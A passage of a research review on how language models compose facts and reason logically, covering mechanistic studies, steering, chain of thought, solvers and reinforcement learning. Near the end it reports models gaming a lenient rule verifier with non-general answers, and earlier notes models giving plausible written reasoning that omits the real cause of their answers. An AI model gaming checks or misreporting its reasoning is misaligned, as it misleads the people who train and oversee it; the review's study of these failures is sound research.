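The explanation also accounts for the failure on the other 5%. To use a fact in the second hop, the network needs a copy of it in the upper layers, and training doesn't reward storing one if the fact never appears in a combination. A network of the same design succeeded at comparing two people's ages, even with facts that had appeared only singly in training. It could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and then compare them, so one copy of each fact was enough. Both tasks use just two facts, so whether the network was systematic depended on where it had to look them up.

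### The second hop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this experiment but tested the two hops separately. Some questions began with a fact that the network had seen only on its own, some ended with one, and some did both. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an ordinary eight-layer network and of a looped network, which the next part explains.

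| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | 100 | 100 |
| Seen only singly | Seen in combinations | over 80 | 97 |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only singly | about 0 | 97 |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | about 0 | 84 |

The ordinary network could use an unpractised fact as the first step of a two-step question, but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network learns "Michelle, birth year, 1964", its lower layers retrieve 1964 and its upper layers only turn it into output. In "Barack, wife, birth year", the lower layers retrieve Michelle, so the upper layers have to get from Michelle to 1964, which training on the single fact didn't teach them to do.

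Two experiments support this diagnosis. In the first, the researchers stopped the relation word from attending to the word before it in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions dropped almost to zero. Blocking attention in the lower layers instead reduced accuracy on single facts and barely affected two-hop questions. In the second experiment, they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, using hidden states for "Michelle" and "birth year" as input instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had previously got wrong, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

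The diagnosis may also explain why the models of Balesni, Korbak and Evans could use a fact from pre-training as the second hop, but not an invented one. An invented fact that a model has seen only on its own is like the second facts in the table's last two rows, while facts from pre-training may well have appeared in combination with others. The diagnosis would also explain why storing the invented fact in later layers did not help, if those layers had only learned to respond to it in another form.

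### Looped networks

If upper layers can't use what lower layers have learned, one remedy is to use the same layers twice. In the looped network, layers 5 to 8 have the same parameters as layers 1 to 4. The first pass turns "Barack, wife" into a state for Michelle. The second pass looks up her birth year with the parameters that learned it from the single fact. This works only if the state from the first pass resembles the one the network produces when it reads Michelle's name.

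Zhang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the network's state for the bridge entity in layer 5 with its state in layer 1 when it processes the entity's name. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

Looping raised accuracy on questions with two unpractised facts from about zero to 84%. The size of this gain is uncertain, since an appendix to the paper gives only 60% for a network with shared parameters. A difference in the number of layers may explain the discrepancy. Looping also worked on natural-language facts from Wikidata. Two network designs scored 62% and 66% on the hardest questions, and 74% and 79% when only the second fact was unpractised. Wang and colleagues had found in 2024 that sharing parameters between the lower and upper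 halves of their network also let it combine unpractised facts, though it learned to do so slowly.

These results make it more plausible, though not certain, that repeated layers contributed to GPT-6 Astra's jump in reasoning without written steps.

Extra passes don't guarantee that a network will reason one step at a time. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a three-layer network with six extra positions for working out an answer without writing words. Each problem is a list of numbers. The task is to multiply the first number by the second and add 1, then do the same with the result and the next number, and so on through the list, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 at each step. For 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the second gives the answer, 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

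With two or three hops, the logit lens could reveal every intermediate result in the extra positions. From four hops on, it could usually reveal only the last one or two. The network was probably exploiting the way later steps can make earlier ones irrelevant. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so much of the earlier calculation no longer affects the answer. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, multiplying by anything but zero preserved all earlier differences. The network then became less accurate, and the signs of step-by-step work largely disappeared. This was a tiny network trained with one particular method, but it shows that a network can have room to work through a sequence of steps without doing so.

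### Symbol-like processing

The experiments so far concern particular facts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about a single operation that applies to anything of the right form. The strongest evidence for such an operation in a pre-trained model comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "fork moon fork, lamp river lamp, stone cup". The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "stone". If the examples had followed the pattern ABB, it would be "cup". The model got 95% of the problems right, even though the words were random and it could not rely on their usual associations.

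Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" detect that the third word of an example matches the first. They record its role, A, instead of the word itself.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the examples to predict that the next word should also be an A.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that plays role A in the unfinished example, which is "stone".

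To separate roles from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played a different role, as in "fork moon fork" and "moon fork fork". Replacing a state at the last "fork" with the one from the other prompt pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Because the word was the same in both prompts, the state must also have carried its role. Switching off the heads in any one of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least relevant heads in the same layers had the same effect only when the researchers removed nearly all of them.

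This is much closer to a symbolic operation than memorised answers would be, because the same heads handle arbitrary words. But the task is very simple, and the roles were not perfectly abstract, since the states in the first two groups still contained some information about the particular word. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might explain content effects, but they did not test this.

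They also left open whether the mechanism depends on the transformer design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern, varying the design and the data. They replaced the state for role A with the state for role B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. The table gives this "flip rate" for transformers once they had learned the task, except in the row with 200 examples, where the network learned its training set but did not generalise.

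| Training data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | about 0 |
| 100,000 examples | 100 |
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5 |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95 |
| 500 or more different words | close to 100 |
| Every word always in the same role | about 0 |

The last row is the most revealing. If "fork" is always an A and "moon" always a B in training, the network can solve the task by memorising each word's role. It did well on new problems of the same kind, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the shortcut. With a vocabulary of 100 words, such networks failed when the test reversed the roles, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed however strongly training had tied words to roles.

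Changing the design made much less difference. Transformers with altered attention had flip rates of 90% to 100%, and even simple networks without attention developed similar role states when their training data were varied. Li and Webb conclude that these states come mainly from varied data, not from the design. This finding partly answers the objection that nothing ensures a network will develop symbol-like structure, since it identifies conditions that reliably produced such structure for one simple task. It also fits the success of meta-learning for compositionality, where a program kept changing what the words meant.

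### From small networks to large models

Some findings from small networks carry over to large ones. Like the eight-layer network after grokking, the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Biran and colleagues tested resolves the bridge entity first when answering two-hop questions. Yang and colleagues' symbol abstraction heads also have close counterparts in Li and Webb's transformers.

The later stages of the symbol task differ between the small and large models. Li and Webb's small transformers had no separate induction and retrieval heads. They gradually rotated the states for the two candidate words until the last layers could read out the right one. A small network can show how a transformer might do a task, but a large model may do it differently. Size also affects how clear a mechanism is. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 solved far fewer of the country puzzles than the 27-billion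 version, and its route through the bridge entity was weaker and noisier.

The larger uncertainty is about training data. In the small experiments, the researchers choose exactly which facts appear in combinations. Nobody has such a list for a model pre-trained on trillions of words, and common facts probably appear in many combinations. The zero accuracy on unpractised second hops therefore applies to facts that appeared in only one form during training. It is most relevant to rare facts, new facts and corrections added by fine-tuning. It does not imply that a large model will fail on well-known facts, which the best models of 2026 often chain without written steps.

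### Validity and plausibility

Internal evidence also helps to explain why models confuse a valid argument with a believable one. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave their ten models two tasks. In one, a model judged whether a syllogism was valid, and in the other, whether a statement was true. The researchers averaged the hidden states just before the answer for all the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

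validity direction = average(called valid) − average(called invalid)

A plausibility direction was computed in the same way from statements that the model called true or false. Each direction is a list of numbers, and adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activations as the model runs is called activation steering. In the later layers, steering with either of the two directions could reverse nearly all of the model's judgements on the task that direction was computed from.

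The validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated judgements, whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction also made models call invalid arguments valid, and adding the validity direction made them call false statements true.

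Models whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar also had larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 5.6 points in the content effect. The method may create some of this relationship, because the validity direction depends on which arguments the model called valid, rightly or wrongly. A biased model calls believable arguments valid more often, so its validity direction will tend to include some plausibility.

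The overlap between the directions can't fully explain the content effect, and it doesn't force a model to confuse the two judgements. When models wrote out their steps, the content effect mostly disappeared, but the directions stayed about as similar. Writing out the steps seems to let a model reach the right verdict without separating the directions. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments also have true premises, but they have not tested this.

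### Steering against the content effect

If the overlap contributes to the bias, pushing the two apart should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average state during the validity task, subtracted the average state during the truth task, and multiplied the result by 1.5. Without changing the model's parameters, they added this vector to the hidden states at one layer while the model judged syllogisms without written steps.

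| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Content effect before (points) | Content effect after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6 | 82.2 | 34.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5 | 96.7 | 21.3 | 4.3 |

Steering reduced the content effect by about four fifths in both models, but Qwen2.5-32B hardly became more accurate. Before steering, it correctly judged about 99% of the arguments where belief and logic agree and 64% of those where they conflict. After steering, its content effect of 7.2 points and average accuracy of 82.2% imply rates of about 86% and 79%. Steering therefore corrected many errors caused by belief but introduced almost as many new ones on arguments that the model had previously judged correctly.

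The results for Qwen3-14B look far better, but its accuracy after steering, 96.70%, is identical to the accuracy the paper reports for the same model with written steps. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer and the multiplier based on how well they worked, which tends to make results look better than they would be on a new task. For the other models, they accepted a layer even if accuracy fell by up to 5%.

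It is also unclear why the steering works. The added numbers reflect every difference between the two tasks, including the wording of the instructions. They may separate validity from plausibility, as intended, or they may just strengthen the instruction to judge validity. The tests covered only syllogisms, so they don't show how the same change would affect a model's other answers. This matters because in ordinary use a model usually has to follow an argument and also notice false premises.

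## Trials of methods for controlling the reasoning

Steering controls a model's reasoning by editing numbers inside the network. Most other methods pass the deduction to a logic program, train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, or have the model write out its steps.

### Written steps and the choice of the next one

Chain of thought began as a prompting method. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few solved problems into a prompt, each with its steps written out. Large models then wrote similar steps for a new problem and answered more accurately. Reasoning models now write such steps without examples. Small models also benefit. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Amos, Caciularu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on two-hop questions. On one set of questions, accuracy was 54.8% with written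 steps and 33.5% without them.

Written steps are useful for control because a person or a program can check each one. Abulhair Saparov and He He checked models' steps in 2023 with a test called PrOntoQA. Its sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate a model's steps back into logic. A problem of this kind might state that every wumpus is a tumpus, every wumpus is a zumpus, every tumpus is blue, and Max is a wumpus, then ask whether Max is blue. "Max is a zumpus" is a valid step, but it doesn't help answer the question.

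The best models of that time, from the GPT-3 family, usually wrote valid individual steps. But when they had several valid steps to choose from, they often took one that led away from the conclusion and then failed to go back and try the others.

*Watch Your Steps* (2024) has models write their steps in a fixed syntax, like the record of a running program, so that researchers can have the model carry out any one step in isolation. Some of the errors were "non-local", meaning that the model had inferred the wrong overall strategy from the worked examples. These errors were associated with more complicated strategies, and checking steps one by one would not catch them.

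### One step at a time

Selection-Inference, which Antonia Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, splits each reasoning step between two prompts. In the first, the model selects a few of the given facts. In the second, it sees only those facts and writes what follows from them. The conclusion joins the list of facts, and the cycle repeats. The model can't invent a premise, because it has to select from the list, and it can't jump to an expected answer, because the second prompt omits the question. The method more than doubled the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on ten logic tasks. But the model still has to choose which facts to use next, which was the weak point in PrOntoQA.

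*ProofWriter* removes that choice by deriving every conclusion. It trains T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, to read a set of facts and rules and write one new conclusion that follows by a single rule. A program adds the conclusion to the text and runs the model again, until the model writes "None". In one problem, Charlie is blue and big, and three of the rules are that blue people are kind, kind people are young, and people who are big and young are quiet. The model concludes that Charlie is kind, then young, then quiet. To answer "Is Charlie quiet?", the program looks for "Charlie is quiet" among the conclusions.

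The study also trained a version that writes the answer and the whole proof at once. The table gives its accuracy in percent on new RuleTaker problems. A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of the possible proofs.

| Depth of proof | Answer right | Proof right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 86.4 |

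At depth 5, the version that writes its answer before the proof answered at least 12.9% of the questions correctly without giving a correct proof. Because the answer comes first, the proof can't have produced it. In the step-by-step version, the answer depends on the steps because the program takes it from the list of conclusions. The two versions scored almost the same on this test, so the more transparent method lost little or no accuracy.

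When a model derives everything it can, the list of conclusions can become very long, and a false conclusion becomes a premise for all later ones. Rules with "not" are also awkward under the closed-world assumption. Suppose the text also said that Charlie is young, and that people who are young and not kind are big. The rule would seem to apply to Charlie until the model concluded that he is kind. A single step can therefore depend on everything that the other rules might still prove.

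### Whether the steps produce the answer

In ordinary chain of thought, the same network writes the steps and the answer, and nothing forces it to base the answer on the steps. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right answer to every solved multiple-choice question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Models can also reach a right answer after wrong steps, as GPT-3 usually did when Dziri and colleagues tested it on multiplication problems of an unfamiliar size.

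The written steps are more likely to matter when a problem is too long for the network to solve in a single pass. If a model fails a ten-hop question when it answers immediately but succeeds after writing the ten steps, the writing must have helped, though a small part of the gain could come from the extra tokens alone, since filler tokens also help. This test becomes less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can chain four or five facts without writing anything, so the argument it writes for a three-hop question may not be how it found the answer.

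Writing out steps can also lower accuracy. In one task that Amos and colleagues used, a coin starts heads up, several people flip it, and the model has to name the final side. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on problems with up to 10 flips until it solved all of them, then tested it on 10 to 100 flips. The model scored 54.7% when it answered directly, close to guessing, and only 12.4% with written steps. A score that far below 50% suggests that the steps often went wrong or never reached a usable answer. Training on up to 40 flips raised the score with written steps to 64.4%.

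The paper's own method, Thinking States, did far better. The model writes a short note after every few words of the problem, and a small network converts the note into numbers that it adds to the next words. Trained on up to 10 flips, this model scored 98.4%. Both models were trained on the same rule for flipping a coin, so the ordinary model probably had trouble tracking its position in a long list.

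### Passing the deduction to a solver

A logic program applies a rule in the same way whatever the subject and however long the proof. Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM (Liangming Pan and colleagues) and LINC (Theo Olausson and colleagues), therefore use a language model only as a translator. For the whale problem, the model might write

Whale(*x*) → Mammal(*x*)

Mammal(*x*) → BellyButton(*x*)

and a prover would then work out whether Whale(*x*) → BellyButton(*x*) follows. If the solver in Logic-LM can't read a translation, the model gets the error message and tries again. LINC translates each problem several times, runs the prover on every version and takes the majority answer.

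With GPT-4 as the translator, LINC beat chain of thought by 26 points on the ProofWriter problems, whose sentences come from templates. It did only about as well as chain of thought on FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in more varied English. The prover is equally reliable on both, so the difference is probably because FOLIO is harder to translate. An error message catches only translations that break the rules of the notation. If the model writes a translation that follows the rules but has the wrong meaning, the solver gives a correct answer to a different problem.

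In FregeLogic, Akinfaderin and Diallo's system for SemEval-2026, five classifiers vote on whether each syllogism is valid. If the vote is three to two, a language model translates the argument for a solver called Z3, which decides instead. Z3 searches for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false, and the argument is valid if there is none. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 960 training syllogisms.

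| Kind of argument | Vote alone | Vote, with Z3 on close votes | Z3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 95.9 | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 96.0 | 93.8 | 53.9 |
| Invalid, believable | 90.2 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 91.9 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| All | 93.4 | 94.3 | 74.7 |

Z3 alone rejected almost half of the valid arguments. The premises of one were that "there are no humans that are not made of glass" and that glass things are always indestructible. Its conclusion, that some indestructible things are humans, follows if humans exist. The translator turned the double negative into "no humans are made of glass", so the conclusion no longer followed. In another argument, the translator treated "birds" and "the class of birds" as two different categories.

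A mistranslation often makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid, so nearly all the errors were valid arguments judged invalid. Believability changed the accuracy of Z3 alone by only 3.4 points on valid arguments and 0.8 on invalid ones. Z3 alone still had a content effect of 26.28 on the competition's measure, because that measure also counts the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

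Using Z3 on close votes brought only a small gain. Its answer replaced the majority's 30 times, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 11. Thirty coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in ten. Akinfaderin and Diallo also had the translator fill in a fixed form, which reduced unusable translations from about 22% to almost none. The form made the translations readable, but it did not make them correct. Kartáč and colleagues' prover-backed system was more accurate in the same competition, which shows that better translation is possible.

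### A prover that the network cannot mislead

Vargas Guzmán and colleagues give the network a safer job. In their hybrid system, the prover does all the deduction and the network only advises it where to look. The prover starts with a list of about 40 statements and a conclusion to prove:

1. One fine-tuned model picks the statements that it expects the proof to need.
2. Another suggests a statement to use in a proof by contradiction.
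3. The prover searches for a proof from the selected statements and tries the suggested contradiction first.
4. If it finds no proof, it starts again with the whole list.

Suppose the list contains "all a are b", "all b are c" and 38 other statements, and the conclusion is "all a are c". If the model picks the first two, the prover finishes almost at once. If it picks the wrong ones, the prover still finds the proof from the full list, but takes longer.

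On just over 2,000 problems, the prover needed a geometric mean of about 500,000 steps without advice and about 250 with it. Models not trained on the shortest chains of "all" statements were less accurate, but with their advice the prover needed only about 500 steps (GPT-4o-mini) or 1,300 (FLAN-T5). The system therefore works well despite the failures of generalisation that the same study found in these models.

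The thousandfold saving is relative to a very basic prover, which tries intermediate statements in no particular order. With 11 categories, it has 110 possible "all" statements to try at each step. A network would save less relative to a prover that followed the chains systematically.

The guarantee also depends on the prover using only the given statements, as Vargas Guzmán and colleagues specify. The fine-tuned models often invented premises, and a prover that accepted one could prove something false, so a program has to discard any premise that is not among those statements. The researchers also avoided the translation problem, because their sentences come from templates that a program can convert to logic and back without error. The 2026 proofs in Lean rest on a similar division of labour.

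### Reinforcement learning on logic problems

Reinforcement learning needs a checker only during training. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful solutions more probable and the others less so.

In Logic-RL (2025), Tian Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says, "Bob and I are both knaves," she must be a knave, because a knight could not say that. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. After this training, the model also did better on competition mathematics.

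That result doesn't show what the model learned, because its pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested skills that the model could not have encountered before. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". If func_15 reverses a string and func_16 doubles every letter, then func_15(abc) is "cba" and func_16(func_15(abc)) is "ccbbaa".

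They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to apply single functions from memory, without seeing their definitions. They then trained it further on some of the functions and tested it on combinations of the others. Some models got this further training through reinforcement learning, and another through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model writes solutions and is then trained to imitate the ones with right answers. The table gives approximate accuracy in percent.

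| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions therefore taught the model something about combining functions that it could apply to longer chains and to functions it had not practised combining. This also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle for which the model had learned only the basic skills. Its accuracy reached 35% on Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty.

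The skill was still far from systematic. The model scored 64% on pairs of functions but only 27% on three. If it had the same independent chance of getting each function right, 64% on pairs would mean 80% per function and about 51% on three. Training greatly reduced errors in which the model ignored or misread the nesting, and 55% of the remaining errors were wrong outputs from a single function. Perhaps single functions are harder to apply to the longer or stranger strings that earlier functions produce.

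### Which problems to practise on

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this experiment in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* by letting later functions also use earlier results, as when the third function uses the outputs of both the first and the second. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to three-function problems, and it scored 4.8% on new four-function problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%.

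Models trained only on three-function problems also did well on single functions, and reinforcement learning raised their scores on these by 43.7 points. It helped much less on combinations the model had already seen. In one comparison, accuracy on three-function problems rose from 83% to 98% for familiar combinations and from 22% to 55% for new ones. Results on new combinations were best when reinforcement learning used different combinations from fine-tuning.

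Mathematics problems show much the same pattern. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a solution required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to the first became part of the second. On three-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on separate problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not improve the combined tasks.

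How well a model learns to solve a problem depends on the shape of the solution as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with new solution shapes. They learned shallow, balanced solutions such as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) before deep, one-sided ones. Solutions that kept branching to the right, such as 2 + (3 × (7 − 5)), remained fragile even when compared with others of the same depth.

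A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. The problems chained several calculations in an unusual number system. Reinforcement learning extended the model's chaining from two parts to between three and five, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills.

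A formula that follows from Kong and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to reconcile the two. Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that include some useful move, such as feeding one result into the next calculation. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between attempts with and without the move, and *R* the overall success rate. Among successful attempts, the share that include the move is higher than *p* by

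*p*(1 − *p*)Δ / *R*.

Suppose a model makes the move in 2% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed half the time while the rest succeed 1% of the time. About 51% of the successful attempts then include the move, so training strongly reinforces it. If the model never makes the move (*p* is zero), the reward has nothing to reinforce. Before training, the models of Yuan and colleagues may have sometimes combined functions, while those in *Select and Improve* perhaps almost never did.

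### New skills or better use of old ones

The same formula makes a sceptical view plausible, since training can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the base model (the model before this training) could already do. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many.

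For example, a base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. A trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% on both. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions.

Yuan and colleagues reply that such comparisons mostly use problems the base model can already solve given enough attempts, so training is unlikely to build a new skill. On the harder combinations in their own tests, the base model almost never succeeded even with many attempts, and reinforcement learning raised pass@*k* substantially. On easier ones, it mainly made right answers more frequent, as Yue and colleagues had found. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the reply with experiments on a small transformer whose training data the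 researchers knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Both sides can be right about the problems they tested. The reply shows that this kind of training can produce new combinations of old skills, which is the part of the dispute that matters for systematicity. Even the sceptical reading is fairly encouraging for control, because a user who asks once benefits when a model goes from occasionally right to usually right.

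### Learning from worked solutions

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written solutions, can add abilities that the base model lacked. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used distillation to compare three kinds of reasoning. The deduction task was to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, the induction task was to continue a number sequence, and the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to facts that would make it true. Larger Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and two 8-billion-parameter models learned from them.

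Training on deduction carried over best to the other kinds of reasoning. Of 16 training runs on deduction, nine improved induction and nine improved abduction. Of the runs on abduction, four improved deduction and five improved induction. Training on these abstract puzzles also raised scores on some tasks in ordinary English, such as detective stories, by up to 14.6 points, but the kind of reasoning trained made little difference to those scores. The best averages for Qwen3-8B were 70.1% after deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction.

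The models may have learned a useful way of setting out a problem from the solutions, but they probably did not learn valid deduction. Models trained on the Llama teacher's solutions had the best averages on the English tasks, even though that teacher solved only 33% of the deduction problems and the researchers did not remove its wrong solutions. Training on the same solutions made Qwen3-8B worse in 43 of 48 tests on the abstract puzzles.

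### When the checker is too lenient

In rule induction, a program can check a model's proposed rule by applying it to the examples. In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) built a generator for such problems. It generates a rule about trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car", along with trains with and without the property and a program that tests any proposed rule. The problems come in 20 levels, and the main score, out of 20, is the sum of the shares solved at each level. Fine-tuning on the correct rules raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 3.6 to 8.8. OpenAI's o3, the best 2025 model they tested, scored 15.5 and solved 45% of the hardest problems.

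The test program was also designed to serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, but a follow-up, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), found a weakness in that use. In one example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The expected rule is that trains with a red car go east. A model can instead write "train 0 goes east", which is not a general rule, but the test program accepts it because it gives both trains the right direction.

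The researchers detected such answers by renaming the trains. The rule "trains with a red car go east" still works when train 0 is renamed t1, but "train 0 goes east" fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, gave some answers that passed only with the original names. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, gave none. In GPT-5 mini, the number of such answers rose from 0 at the low reasoning setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 cases occurred in the harder half of the levels.

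Differences between commercial models could have many causes, so the researchers also trained two identical models with different checkers. The model whose checker used the original names increasingly earned its reward with lists, while the model whose checker renamed the trains rarely did. These shortcuts resemble those seen with SimpleLogic, but here the reward encourages the model to find them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically how average reward can rise while correctness falls, and proposes a correction based on checking a sample of answers more carefully.

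### The three demands

Controllable reasoning has to follow the given premises, carry a correction through to its consequences, and ignore irrelevant changes.

A solver can use only the premises in its input, so no stored fact can interfere with "Suppose that mammals have no belly buttons". For the same reason, it can't answer the original whale question until someone adds that a whale is a mammal. If the language model supplies that fact, the argument again depends on the model's beliefs, including its false ones. Writing out the reasoning steps removed most of the content effect in Qwen3-14B, but it gives less protection than a solver because a model can still include a stored fact in a step. Reinforcement learning encourages a model to follow strange premises only if the training problems contain them. If belief and logic always agree in training, relying on belief earns the same reward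 as following the premises.

Corrections are easiest to make when a program derives its conclusions from scratch. If one sentence in the input of a solver or of the step-by-step ProofWriter changes, the next run recomputes everything that depends on it. Facts that a model has to learn in training are harder to correct. Kong and colleagues left a third of the functions out of the reinforcement stage and then added them back in two ways. Practising the missing functions one at a time did not help much with longer combinations, but practising them in combinations helped. A model corrected by training on one new rule is therefore likely to struggle with questions that combine that rule with others.

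Once a problem is translated correctly, its names and the order of its premises don't affect a sound solver's verdict, but wording can still change the translation. Networks can learn to ignore some changes directly. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues trained models on shuffled lists of premises, and the models then handled new orders perfectly. Helff and colleagues built the same demand into the reward by renaming the trains in the checker. A checker could also enforce the other two demands by changing a premise and rewarding the model only if its conclusions change accordingly, but Helff and colleagues tested only renaming.
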